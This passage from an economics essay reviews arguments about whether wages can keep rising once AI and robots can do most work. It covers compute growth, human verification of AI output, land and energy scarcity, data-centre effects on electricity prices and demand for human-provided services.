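*Getting Korea's Narrative Right* (2025), from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, dismisses complete automation as an "extreme and implausible assumption". It responds to Korean commentators who had used Restrepo's paper to argue for public ownership of compute. It calls Restrepo's model a "theoretical boundary case" and points to regulation, slow-moving organisations and the technical limits of AI. ITIF is right that Restrepo's paper doesn't predict a rapid collapse of labour income. But these obstacles would only delay the outcome the model describes, and the history of automation that ITIF cites comes from periods when machines couldn't do most work.

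Thompson and colleagues show that the result may not need complete automation. They doubt that compute could ever replace athletes, because human struggle is part of what makes sport worth watching. But output could still grow without limit if machines could do a set of tasks that was enough to sustain growth, with people doing the rest. In their example, the value of the tasks left to people also stops rising, so pay would be capped by what customers were willing to spend instead of by the cost of a machine.

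So a weak break could happen while people still did some tasks that no machine could do, but only if the economy could grow without those tasks. If machines could do everything except grow food, for example, farm workers' pay would soar. Restrepo accepts that people might value some art very highly, but argues in his slides that this would support growing wages only for a select few.

### Constant returns and the supply of compute

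Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling both compute and labour doubles output. Thompson and colleagues point out that rare minerals, which neither people nor AI can simply produce more of, might prevent this. The assumption also applies to consumers, because Restrepo measures output by how much people value what they get. Thompson and colleagues note that people spend differently as they grow richer, can have enough of some things, and want others mainly because their neighbours lack them.

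Dropping the assumption of constant returns wouldn't necessarily help workers. If minerals were scarce, each new unit of compute would add less output than the last. Pay depends on how much a unit of compute adds, so it would fall as compute grew instead of staying level. A shift in spending would help workers only if it favoured things that machines couldn't supply.

The supply of compute is a better reason to doubt the model's predictions. Restrepo assumes that compute will grow, without asking who would pay for it or whether they would make money. Thompson and colleagues cite figures showing that ordinary processors' performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Chips designed for AI have done better, though they face the same physical limits. Better software has made up for much of the slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms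 improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have.

Even so, Thompson and colleagues think many tasks might stay unprofitable to automate for a long time, which would lead investors to stop building compute well before it becomes abundant. They cite an estimate for computer vision in which employing people remains worthwhile for decades, even if the cost of automation halves every year. A cost that halves every year falls about a millionfold in 20 years, so this can be true only of tasks that are extremely expensive to automate today.

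If compute stopped growing after machines had taken over all the bottleneck work, the labour share would stop falling but pay would remain at its ceiling. In the worked example, a limit of 12,000 units of compute would keep the labour share at 9% and wages at 10 and 2. If growth stopped earlier, before there was enough compute to do all the bottleneck work, more spending on the remaining work would still raise pay, so the link would survive. That wouldn't make workers better off overall, because in a gradual transition their total pay would be below the ceiling.

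### Checking what machines do

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, respond to Restrepo's title by writing that "humans will indeed be missed". They argue that growth will depend on people's capacity to verify what AI has done. The cost of having a machine do a task falls quickly as compute improves, but the cost of checking the result falls much more slowly because checking takes human time and experience. For example, an AI system might write a thousand contracts in the time a lawyer takes to read one.

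If a lawyer needed an hour to check every 100 contracts, 10,000 extra contracts would create 100 hours of work, however cheap they became to write. Lawyers' pay could rise without limit as machines produced more for them to check. This is the opposite of Restrepo's conclusion, and the only difference in the premises is that Catalini and colleagues think no amount of compute can fully replace a human checker.

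Using one AI system to check another can create false confidence, because systems with similar training may share the same blind spots. This is a serious argument against careless checking, but a weaker one against machine checking in general. Engineers can test software by running it and a bridge by putting a load on it. Systems built in different ways would also have fewer mistakes in common. Human checkers share blind spots too, and they get tired.

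The argument is stronger where work is judged by what people want, since only people can finally decide whether a machine has understood them. It is also strong where someone must accept legal responsibility, although the law could change. If a machine can do the rest of the checking at some finite cost, that checking is one more bottleneck task that compute will eventually take over.

Firms may not pay for human checking even when it is needed. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to skip it, because the firms keep the savings while other people bear much of the risk. They also fear a shortage of qualified checkers. Lawyers learn to judge contracts by writing simple ones, and if AI writes those, fewer people will gain the experience to check difficult ones. A few experts might then earn a great deal while the usual way into their profession disappeared.

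### How soon the limit could matter

Restrepo's long-run results describe where an economy ends up after compute has grown enormously. Benzell and Fradkin doubt that these results reveal much about the next hundred years. Benzell thinks the labour share has a more than 90% chance of falling a lot within a century of AGI, but a less than 10% chance of dropping below about 1%. He also sees a 70% chance that average real wages will be higher by then than today, and Fradkin suggested 80%. These are informal guesses by two economists, but they show that someone can accept most of Restrepo's reasoning and still expect workers to become richer.

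Restrepo's figures allow a rough estimate of the timing. He puts the capacity of a human brain at between 10^16 and 10^18 calculations a second. (Lichtenberg mistakenly gives the higher figure for all human brains combined.) Eight billion brains would have about 100,000 to 10 million times the capacity of the world's computers in 2023. If replacing a person took as much compute as a whole brain, the world's computing capacity would have to grow by that factor before the labour share had to fall to 50%.

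The world's computing capacity grew about a thousandfold between 2007 and 2023. At that pace, it would match that of human brains in 27 to 37 years, and about 11 years later the labour share could be no higher than 1%. These dates depend heavily on the growth rate. If compute grew by only 3% a year, a single tenfold increase would take 78 years. Machines might also need much less compute than a brain to do a person's job, which would bring the dates forward. None of this applies until machines can do all the bottleneck work, including physical work.

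Forecasts for the next few years need a different model from Restrepo's, because his workers move instantly to whatever pays best and are never unemployed while they search for new work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of unemployment and covers 2026 to 2030. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows by 15% a year and the labour share falls from 60% to 45%. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, because people who lose their jobs have to search for work in other occupations.

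## Land, energy and the possibility of pay below the cost of living

Restrepo's ceiling ties a worker's pay to the cost of a machine, but it doesn't determine whether that pay covers food and rent. If it doesn't, the weak break has become a strong one. That could happen because wages fall, or because demand from machines raises the price of the land and energy that people need. Barnett argues that wages will probably end up below subsistence, the minimum a person needs to stay alive, because AI workers will multiply while something they depend on stays scarce. He expects the scarce input to be factories and other equipment at first, and land and energy later.

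### More workers than equipment

Barnett starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

output = A × L^a × K^b

L is the number of workers, K is ordinary capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b are fractions that set how strongly output responds to each input. In a competitive market a worker earns what one more worker would add to output:

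wage = a × A × L^(a − 1) × K^b

If AI can do every job, L includes AI systems as well as human workers. Because a is less than 1, the wage falls as L grows. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, ten times as many workers sharing the same amount of equipment would each earn 60% less. Barnett thinks such a shortage of equipment is plausible, because the world's compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a monumental task.

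The wage recovers if equipment also grows tenfold, or if technology improves about 2.5-fold. AI workers could help with both by building factories and doing research. Barnett therefore thinks wages could rise for many years after AI can do every job.

### When land can't double

Equipment can eventually catch up with the number of workers, but land can't. Barnett adds it to the formula as W:

output = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where a + b + c = 1

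Doubling labour, capital and land would double output, but in practice people can double only labour and capital. Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. Doubling labour and capital then multiplies output by 2^0.9, or about 1.87, so output per worker falls by about 7%. The wage is a fixed fraction of output per worker in this formula, so it falls by the same percentage.

| Labour and capital multiplied by | Output multiplied by (c = 0.1) | Wage, start = 1 (c = 0.1) | Wage, start = 1 (c = 0.3) |
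|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.87 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 7.9 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 501 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 251,000 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

When c is 0.1, the economy has to grow enormously before wages fall much, and doubling technology would make up for a thousandfold increase in workers and equipment. The exponent c is also the share of income that landowners receive. Trammell notes that the share of income going to natural resources is fairly small today, and concludes that their scarcity is a weak force for now.

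But the formula keeps that share constant however scarce land becomes. If other inputs can't easily replace land, the share rises. For example, let X stand for labour and capital together:

output = 1 ÷ (0.9 ÷ X + 0.1 ÷ W)

When X grows tenfold and land stays fixed, the wage falls by 72% and landowners' share of income rises from 10% to 53%. Output can never exceed ten times its starting level, however many workers there are. Landowners' small share today is therefore a poor guide to an economy with vastly more machines.

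Better technology could keep offsetting the shortage of land only if it never stopped improving. Barnett argues that it must eventually stop, because productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output per worker by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Once it does, he expects a return to the conditions before the Industrial Revolution, when farmland was scarce, technology improved slowly and population growth held wages near subsistence.

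### Below the human minimum

In the pre-industrial economy, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because people starved, workers became scarcer, and wages recovered. Machines that can replace people remove this floor, because wages can then fall as low as the cost of running a machine.

A human body uses about 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours of food energy a day. A machine that ran on the same power could work an eight-hour shift on 0.8 kilowatt-hours. If its hardware cost almost nothing, no employer would pay a person more for that shift than the price of the machine's electricity. Whatever the price of electricity, a day's pay would buy only a third as much energy as a day's food contains. Barnett adds that machines don't get tired or distracted, so they could do more work with the same energy.

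Hardware is far from free today. The $31,000 robot in the earlier calculation cost $1.55 an hour, excluding electricity and supervision. As long as machines are expensive to build, their cost supports a much higher wage than the cost of their energy alone would.

In January 2025 Barnett put the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. These are personal guesses, not model results, and they take into account laws that protect human workers and customers who prefer human workers. They cover only wages, and Barnett is broadly optimistic that people could live well on other income.

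The argument from physical limits is a reason to expect wages to fall eventually, but it gives little reason to expect this by 2045. At 1% a year, productivity would rise by only 22% in 20 years. The 20-year figure makes more sense if one expects AI workers to multiply faster than equipment, or AI to speed up growth so much that the economy reaches those limits early.

### Conditions under which workers must gain

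Some economists have proved results that seem to rule out Barnett's conclusion. Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, show that better technology must raise the average real wage if four conditions hold:

- Doubling every input doubles output.
- The interest rate stays constant.
- Markets are competitive.
- Machines and other investment goods don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods.

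Even without the condition on prices, at least one group of workers must gain. If people can move freely between occupations, every group does.

In the simplest case, with one kind of good and one kind of worker, competition holds the return on machines to the going interest rate because anyone can save and build more of them. When technology improves, output rises but the owners of machines still earn only that rate. The rest of the gain goes to workers because nobody else has a claim on it.

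The first condition fails when land is fixed. If firms double labour and machines but cannot double land, output less than doubles, and landowners also have a claim on the gain. Caselli and Manning acknowledge this possibility and suggest that if robots needed a rare mineral, the benefits might go to its owners instead of workers. They correctly add that most warnings about robots rest on a different argument, though Barnett does make this one.

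Complete automation creates another problem for the proof, which relies on labour being scarce. If firms can build robots as good as people, they can produce as much labour as they like. Caselli and Manning say that wages would then eventually fall to zero, but so would all prices, in an economy of "total abundance". They concede that their method can't describe how an economy would get there. If land is fixed, though, food would still cost something, because growing it uses land that machines could use.

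A long AI boom might also violate the condition that interest rates don't rise. Caselli and Manning see no clear reason for rates to rise, but they compare economies that have stopped growing, and in standard models faster growth raises interest rates. Their result is a good answer to the claim that any labour-saving invention must hurt workers as a whole, but it doesn't cover an economy where machines can replace everyone and land is scarce.

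### When full automation raises wages

In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trammell worked out what happens to wages when machines can produce everything people want. The answer depends on how output changes when labour and capital both double, and on whether machines replace people perfectly or people still add something that extra machines can't quite match.

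| When labour and capital double | People still add something | Machines replace people perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Output less than doubles | Unclear | Wages fall |
| Output doubles | Wages rise | Unclear |
| Output more than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Trammell illustrates the case where output doubles and people still add something with a formula that amounts to:

output = (√machines + √people)²

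With one person and one machine, output is 4 and the wage is 2. With 100 machines, output is 121 and the wage is 11, and with 10,000 machines the wage is 101. Pay keeps rising even though labour's share of income falls from 50% to 1% and machines could make everything by themselves. Restrepo's ceiling does not apply to this formula because no fixed number of machines can replace a person.

In the case where wages fall, people and machines are interchangeable and output grows only with the square root of their total number. One person working alone would earn 0.5. Adding 99 machines would cut the wage to 0.05, because each worker, human or machine, would have much less land and energy to work with.

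If machines replace people perfectly and output doubles, wages stop growing, but theory doesn't determine the level at which they stop. Korinek and Suh calculate that this level would be low. Trammell objects that their calculation depends on an arbitrary choice about which features of today's economy stay the same.

Many people ask why anyone would hire them if a robot could do the same work for the price of a kilowatt-hour. Trammell replies that a kilowatt-hour that could do so much would be very valuable, so power companies could charge a lot for it and wages wouldn't have to fall. This is true of money wages, but workers also buy energy, both directly and in their food. If a day's work is worth one kilowatt-hour, a day's pay buys only one kilowatt-hour, however high the price of energy rises.

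Barnett commented that Trammell had identified almost exactly the conditions he had set out, and that they differed mainly on how likely those conditions were. Trammell answered that he might be the more pessimistic of the two, because of a risk that doesn't depend on land. If firms that use only machines become far more productive, owners will move their capital there from firms that give people equipment to work with. If capital earns a third of income in the firms that employ people, a hundredfold rise in the productivity of machine-only firms would lead owners to withdraw 99.9% of the equipment people use, and wages would fall by 90%. Fast enough improvement in the tools people use could prevent this.

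### Competition from more capable people

Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, argues from history instead. Over the past three centuries, population growth, better transport and global communication have brought each worker into competition with tens or hundreds of millions of others. Less skilled people faced many rivals who were better at every task, yet their incomes rose a great deal because they specialised and traded with more capable workers. Tabarrok also points to the long stability of labour's share of income, and attributes its apparent fall since the 1990s to statistics that miss benefits such as employer-provided health insurance.

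The comparison is evidence against the idea that more capable rivals always ruin everyone else. But those rivals were people, who needed about as much food as the workers they competed with and took some 20 years to raise. They couldn't work for long at a wage too low to feed a person, but machines might, so we can't tell from the past three centuries what happens when the new workers don't need food. Tabarrok later accepted that high wages aren't guaranteed and that the argument "is not a mathematical deduction".

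### What happened to horses

Horses did lose in competition with machines. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Their numbers had grown throughout the railway age because horses had to haul the increasing volume of rail goods to and from the station. Then cars, lorries and tractors took over that work as well.

Horses still had a comparative advantage in something, but their owners had to pay for feed, stabling and care whether or not the horses worked. Once a horse's work was worth less than its upkeep, the equivalent of a wage below subsistence, its owner had no financial reason to breed another.

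Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people's time and urban land for stables became too valuable to spend on horses. Food mattered less, in Smith's account, because calories became cheaper over the period.

Tabarrok gives three reasons to expect people to fare better than horses did. Engines were almost perfect substitutes for horses, whereas AI may be a thousand times better than people at one job and only twice as good at another. Unlike horses, people can use new technology. And people own the machines, so they will spend some of the gains on things that other people make.

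The point about substitutes is weaker than it looks, because machines' advantage over people also varied between goods in the earlier two-good economy, and pay still stopped rising. New technology helps people only if machines can't use it better than people can. Human buyers support human jobs only when they want something that machines can't supply at a lower price.

A more important difference between people and horses is that people can own property and vote. Owners could sell unwanted horses for slaughter, but a person who loses a job may own a house or a pension, and can vote for a government that taxes the owners of machines. These protections help people survive without making their work more valuable. People could therefore lose their work to machines, as horses did, and still fare much better than the horses.

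### Competition for land and energy

Smith thinks people and AI compete mainly for energy. If AI becomes valuable enough, its owners could bid up the price of energy until ordinary people can't afford electricity, manufactured goods or even food. His hopes for well-paid human work therefore depend on AI's owners not outbidding ordinary people for necessities.

Suppose a hectare of farmland can feed five people. Covered with solar panels, it might supply an average of 100 kilowatts, enough to run 100 machines that each use one kilowatt to do one person's work. If the machines and panels cost nothing, the owner would grow food only if food for five people sold for as much as the work of 100. A year's food for one person would then cost 20 years' pay.

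The result depends heavily on the cost of hardware. If hardware took 95% of what the machines earned, the hectare would bring in as much as the work of five people, and a year's pay would buy exactly a year's food, with nothing left for rent. At 99%, food would take a fifth of a worker's pay. This is why Smith considers it so important that turning energy into compute is very expensive.

Companies would also put solar panels in deserts before they covered good farmland, so people wouldn't face this competition until machines had used up a great deal of unfarmed land. Still, markets have sometimes sent necessities to distant buyers who could pay more. Smith cites the Colorado River, where agribusiness takes most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short. He also mentions a late nineteenth-century famine in India that killed millions and that historians think cash crops made worse.

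In his 2026 introduction to the essay, Smith favours some limit on data centres, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. To protect people's food and heating, a limit would only have to leave them enough land and power. That is much easier than keeping pay growing, which required an ever tighter cap in the economy with two goods.

A physical limit prevents some of the work that machines would otherwise have done. In the example, keeping the hectare for food feeds five people but gives up the work of 100 machines. Taxing the machines' owners and giving people the money would let people bid for the land themselves, and owners could still use any land that people didn't need. But this works only if governments can collect the tax, so a physical limit may be safer where owners could move their profits abroad or block the tax.

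### What electricity prices show so far

If machines were starting to outbid people for energy, one of the first signs would be higher electricity prices. Data centres' share of US electricity use rose from 1.9% in 2018 to 4.4% in 2023, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026). Household electricity prices roughly tracked inflation from 2019 to 2024, then rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025. But Rivera Rivota and colleagues also point to storm damage, ageing power lines and the price of natural gas as causes of higher prices. In California, wildfires account for about 17% of the revenue utilities need to collect.

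The rise in electricity prices looks small over a longer period. *Factors Impacting Retail Electricity Prices in the United States*, by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and The Brattle Group, reports that the average retail price in 2025 was 3% higher than in 2019 and 6% lower than in 2010, after adjusting for inflation.

Researchers who have tried to isolate the effect of data centres disagree about whether they raise or lower electricity prices. Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Growth?*, estimate that the arrival of data centres between 2010 and 2024 raised household prices by 2.1%, and average prices at investor-owned utilities by 5.6%. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, find that data centres lowered household prices by about 6% between 2019 and 2024.

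Companies may build data centres where power is already cheap. To account for this, Watten and colleagues used the 1947 plan for the interstate highways, because fibre-optic cables mostly follow those roads and data centres need fast connections. States with more planned highway attracted more data centres for reasons that had little to do with electricity prices. The method fails if the highways affected today's prices in ways that the study didn't control for.

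A new data centre could, in principle, raise or lower other customers' electricity prices. Utilities have to run more expensive power stations to supply it, which raises prices, but it also helps to pay for power lines and other fixed costs, which lowers everyone else's share. Watten and colleagues warn that prices could rise if data centres grow faster than utilities can add cheap capacity.

Data centres may already have begun to raise power prices. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a study of 42 American utilities that attributes to new data centres about 4% of the rise in household prices between 2020 and 2025, and 15% of the rise for industry. For a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, that adds $1.70 a month. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), which models the wholesale market where utilities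 buy power, estimated in March that data centres had already raised prices there by 2% to 6%, and that the increase could reach 20% to 50% by 2028. The forecast is very uncertain, however. In October, *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gave the Dallas Fed's preferred estimate for 2028 as 12.3%.

Even the higher figures are far from what Smith fears. At the July 2026 price of 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour, the same home pays about $2,200 a year for electricity, less than 4% of a $60,000 salary. The price would have to rise about 27-fold to use up the whole salary, but people would struggle long before that because it also takes energy to produce food and everything else they buy. Small increases can still hurt people with little money. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) reports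 that poorer rural households have borne a disproportionate share of the costs.

These studies cover a period when data centres used roughly a twentieth of the country's electricity and utilities could still build more power stations. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects the share to reach 11.8% by 2030, according to EconoTimes. That would put more strain on the grid, but almost nine-tenths of the electricity would still go to other uses.

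## Work that customers want a person to do

The ceilings on pay described so far apply only if customers will accept a machine's work in place of a person's at a low enough price, and for some purchases they may not. Even if a robot played a violin concerto flawlessly, some of the audience would still rather hear a person play it. To those listeners the two concerts are different products, so cheaper robots don't make the violinist less necessary. Work like this is the main way the link between spending and jobs could survive complete automation.

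In *What will be scarce?*, Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that people value partly because a person provides them. The sector includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality as well as art. Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall, but argues that it won't fall to zero, because spending will keep moving towards work in which a person is part of the product.

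### Why richer people might buy more human work

Coffee is a useful test because vending machines have sold it for decades. Starbucks spent years automating its cafés, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said ceramic cups and handwritten notes on cups had encouraged customers to stay. This is one company's judgement about today's machines, but Imas thinks it fits a much older pattern.

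Structural change is the movement of workers and spending between industries as a country grows richer. As farming became more productive and food got cheaper, spending moved to manufactured goods and later to services, because people can eat only so much. Imas expects AI to make most goods that machines can produce cheap too, leaving people with money for whatever they want more of as they get richer.

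Spending could shift because some things become cheaper relative to others (a price effect) or because richer people want a different mix of things even at the same prices (an income effect). Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri separated the two in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (2020), using data from 39 countries since the Second World War. They estimated that income effects explain over 73% of the shifts in employment between sectors that their model predicts. In an earlier study of the United States alone, Timo Boppart gave the two effects roughly equal weight.

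Comin and colleagues also estimated how American households' spending responds to their total budget. When the budget grows by 10%, spending on services grows by about 12%, on manufactured goods by about 8% and on food at home by about 4%. This supports Imas's view that services are a luxury, but it doesn't show that people are paying for human company, because the services include housing, utilities and television subscriptions.

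Imas also looks at what rich households buy. The top fifth of American households by income spent about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth in 2022, and the gap was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. Joachim Hubmer's *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* likewise found that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on products that take a lot of labour to make.

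People might eventually have enough dinners and massages too, but Imas argues that part of what they want is exclusivity. The philosopher René Girard argued that people desire things because others desire them, and Imas adds that they want them even more when others can't have them. Economic growth can't satisfy this desire, because only a few people can hire the most sought-after chef, however rich everyone becomes.

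### What people pay when they know who did the work

Imas and Kristof Madarasz tested whether people value exclusivity by telling some participants that a randomly chosen group would be unable to buy a product. Willingness to pay for the same product roughly doubled. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't showing off, and the exclusion was random, so it gave them no information about quality.

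Imas then worked with Graelin Mandel on an experiment that compared people with machines. Participants bid for physical art prints, and Imas told Patel that they paid real money. Each participant saw only one version of the offer, which described the print as the work of either a person or AI, and as either the only copy or one of 500. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print and 21% to the value of an AI-made one. If both prints sold for $50 as one of 500, the only copy would sell for $72 if a person made it and $60.50 if AI did.

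Imas concludes that people think anyone could reproduce AI's work, however few copies exist. The exact gap is uncertain, because the essay doesn't give the number of bidders and Imas said in the interview that AI prints showed no difference at all. The result suggests that the premium for human work is largest when the work is unique. That is good for employment, because one-off work takes a person's time for every sale, whereas an artist can design a print once and sell 500 copies.

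Many other studies have people judge the same work and vary only what they are told about its maker. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews this research and reports that people rate paintings, music and news headlines lower when they believe a machine produced them. The usual explanations are that people value the effort behind a work, its connection to its maker and the experience of a human mind.

But people who rate AI work lower don't always pay less for it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people a short story, telling some that a person had written it and others that AI had. Those who believed AI had written it rated it significantly lower. Yet the study found no difference between the two groups in how long they spent reading, or in how much money or work they would give to finish the story. When asked afterwards, almost 40% said they would have paid less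 for a story by AI, according to Stuff (2025). What people say about human work may therefore be a poor guide to what they will buy.

Columbia Business School describes six experiments with 2,965 participants between 2017 and 2023, in which people tended to judge human art more impressive when they compared it with AI art. They didn't value the same piece more highly when AI wasn't mentioned. Artists may therefore be able to charge more by reminding buyers that AI made much of the art on sale.

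Customers' preference for human work protects jobs only if they can tell who did the work. Research reported by ProMarket (2026) found that listeners enjoy AI-generated music, and even prefer it, until they learn where it came from. A seller who hides the use of AI could therefore charge the premium for human work without employing anyone to do it. This is easy with a song but much harder with a waiter, at least while robots are easy to distinguish from people. Imas expects certifying human work to become an occupation.

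### If total spending rises tenfold

Suppose people spend 100 in total, of which 20 goes to services that they want a person to provide. Machines then take over everything else, and total spending rises to 1,000. How much goes to human services depends on their income elasticity, the percentage by which spending on them grows when total spending grows by 1%:

spending on human services = 20 × 10^elasticity

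At the start, 60 people earn 1 each, 20 of them in human services and 40 in other work. The table shows pay if only the original 20 provide human services, and pay if the 40 displaced workers join them. All the money spent on human services goes to the people who provide them.

| Income elasticity | Spent on human services | Share of total | Pay with 20 workers | Pay with 60 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
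| 0.5 | 63 | 6% | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 200 | 20% | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| 1.2 | 317 | 32% | 15.8 | 5.3 |
| 1.3 | 399 | 40% | 20.0 | 6.7 |

Because the number of people is fixed, the extra spending raises pay instead of creating more jobs. With an elasticity of 0.5, human services shrink from 20% of spending to 6%, but the original 20 workers would earn three times as much. If the displaced workers join them, pay stays about what it was before. With an elasticity of 1.3, human services reach 40% of spending, and all 60 workers earn almost seven times as much as before.

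Labour received 60% of spending at the start and receives a smaller share in every row, which fits Imas's limited claim. The link between demand and employment weakens but doesn't disappear. When total spending is 1,000, an extra unit adds about 0.03 to total pay at an elasticity of 0.5, 0.2 at an elasticity of 1 and 0.5 at an elasticity of 1.3.

An elasticity of 1.3 could not last forever, because human services would take up all spending once it had grown about 214-fold. International data from Comin and colleagues suggest that the effect fades earlier. In 2000, the elasticity for services was 1.29 in Tanzania but only 1.04 in the Netherlands, where people already spent far more on services.

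The table also assumes that when human services become more expensive, customers cut back just enough to keep their total spending on them the same. If a 1% rise in price made customers buy 2% less, then at an income elasticity of 1.3 the original 20 workers' pay would rise about 4.5-fold instead of 20-fold, and their share of spending would fall to 9%. So the result depends as much on how readily people switch to machines as on how much they want human work when they are rich. Imas told Patel that economists have no data on these elasticities, and called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect it.

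### New things for machines to make

Trammell is sceptical of Imas's conclusion, but has worked out how even a mild taste for human work could dominate the economy. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), which sets out his argument, starts with people whose satisfaction follows this formula:

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the quantity of machine-made goods per person and L is the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human services up to 1. Machines can produce more and more, but the supply of human services is limited. If L stays at 1 and prices reflect what one more unit adds to satisfaction, people spend 9% of their money on human services when K is 1, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10. By then they have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them.

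Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, because the formula is based on a fixed list of things that machines can make. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000, when people there bought horses, cheese and yurts. These economists could have predicted that everyone would eventually have enough of these goods and spend the rest of their income on singers. A thousand years later, people are much richer but spend almost nothing on singers. They buy cars and smartphones instead, which no number of horses could replace. In the United States, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of the economy, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%.

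Soft drinks show the same thing on a smaller scale. Coca-Cola's original drink had more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth today. Its rivals invented hundreds of other drinks. If they had only made more 7Up, people would have tired of it and Coke's share would have risen. Coke is still unique, but that hasn't protected its market share, and Trammell suspects that being human will protect workers no better. AI would also speed up the invention of new products.

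This undermines Imas's use of rich households as a guide to the future. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell wrote that nobody could learn how an American with $40,000 in 2026 spends money by studying someone with 40 times the average income in medieval England. The rich can buy only what exists in their own time. Hubmer's data also support this objection, because labour's share of American income fell as the country grew richer, even though the rich spent a larger share of their budgets on labour than others did at every date.

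Imas answers that performers are too narrow an example. Education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans, and these services grew while factories turned out new products of every kind. Craftsmen did lose their trade to factories, but Imas says most buyers at the time were too poor to pay extra for a handmade shirt.

History doesn't show which of them is right. Spending on teaching and nursing held up as many new goods appeared, but machines couldn't teach or nurse, so customers never had to choose between a person and a machine. Trammell's examples have a similar weakness, because a new soda competes with Coke on taste, and a smartphone doesn't offer what people get from a nurse.

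Another disadvantage of human services is that they usually take up the customer's time. Someone who spends an evening at the theatre gives up other ways to spend it, and Trammell writes that he would pay not to watch most films, including most of those he would somewhat enjoy. If machine-made entertainment became good enough, people might turn down a human performance even if it were free. They could also turn down a free ride with a human taxi driver, once a driverless car is more pleasant and comes with a robot to carry the bags.

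### Buyers who don't want a person

Only human customers care whether a person serves them. Patel described a machine economy that builds factories and does research in a closed loop, with no demand for human baristas. For example, an automated steel mill could sell to an automated factory that sells robots back to the mill. Human services can therefore only take a share of what people consume. If people consume 80% of what the economy produces and spend a quarter of that on human services, those services receive 20% of output. If consumption falls to 20% of output because owners put the rest into more machines, the same quarter is only 5% of output.

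The machine economy could still be small in money terms even if the number of machines is enormous. Patel gave the example of transistors. Their number has grown at least a trillionfold, yet the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen because each transistor became so cheap. Trammell worries that the few owners who always want more machines would save more than everyone else and end up with most of the wealth. Their wish for status wouldn't necessarily help workers either, because a billionaire can compete with other billionaires by building rockets instead of hiring more household staff.

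Restrepo rejects the idea of a human product. In his model, a preference for people only raises the amount of compute a machine needs. Suppose a machine gives a massage for $10 and a customer would pay $40 more for a human masseur, who can then charge up to $50. If better machines reduce that premium to $5, the limit drops to $15. If instead the customer's income doubles and the $40 premium doubles with it, the limit rises to $90, and the link between spending and pay holds. The outcome depends on whether growing incomes raise the premium faster than better machines reduce it.

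Restrepo's position holds only if enough compute could eventually eliminate the premium for any work that the economy must keep expanding. Trammell agrees with him about the likely outcome but is less sure of this assumption. He grants that even a quintillion-dollar effort might not produce entertainment that people would rather watch than the footballer Lionel Messi or the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

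### Five hard cases

*The Human Premium*, a newsletter essay, suggests sorting jobs by whether the worker is only the customer's route to a service or is part of what the customer is buying. Bank customers and travellers used to say they valued tellers and travel agents, then switched to cash machines and booking websites. Most jobs combine both roles, so a useful test is whether customers would still want the person if a machine gave them the same result.

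Call-centre work mostly doesn't need a person in the customer's eyes, because a caller who wants a refund cares about getting the refund. *The Human Premium* disagrees, citing a study by Ramp and Revelio Labs of 21,559 American firms. Customer-service staff grew by about 6% at firms that spent heavily on AI, and the essay suggests that companies may be selling access to people as a premium feature. But total staff at those firms grew by about 10% over two years, so customer service probably became a smaller part of the workforce. Growing firms also have more customers to serve, which could explain the extra customer-service staff.

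Doctors are a stronger case. Imas told Patel that seeing patients is only one of a doctor's tasks, alongside insurance forms and calls to drug companies. Machines could do the other tasks, and patients might still pay more to hear a diagnosis from a person who can comfort them. The occupation would then survive, but it might shrink. If doctors spend a quarter of their time with patients and machines take over the rest, a quarter as many doctors could handle the same consultations. Employment would stay the same only if patients wanted about four times as much time with doctors, perhaps through longer and more frequent appointments.

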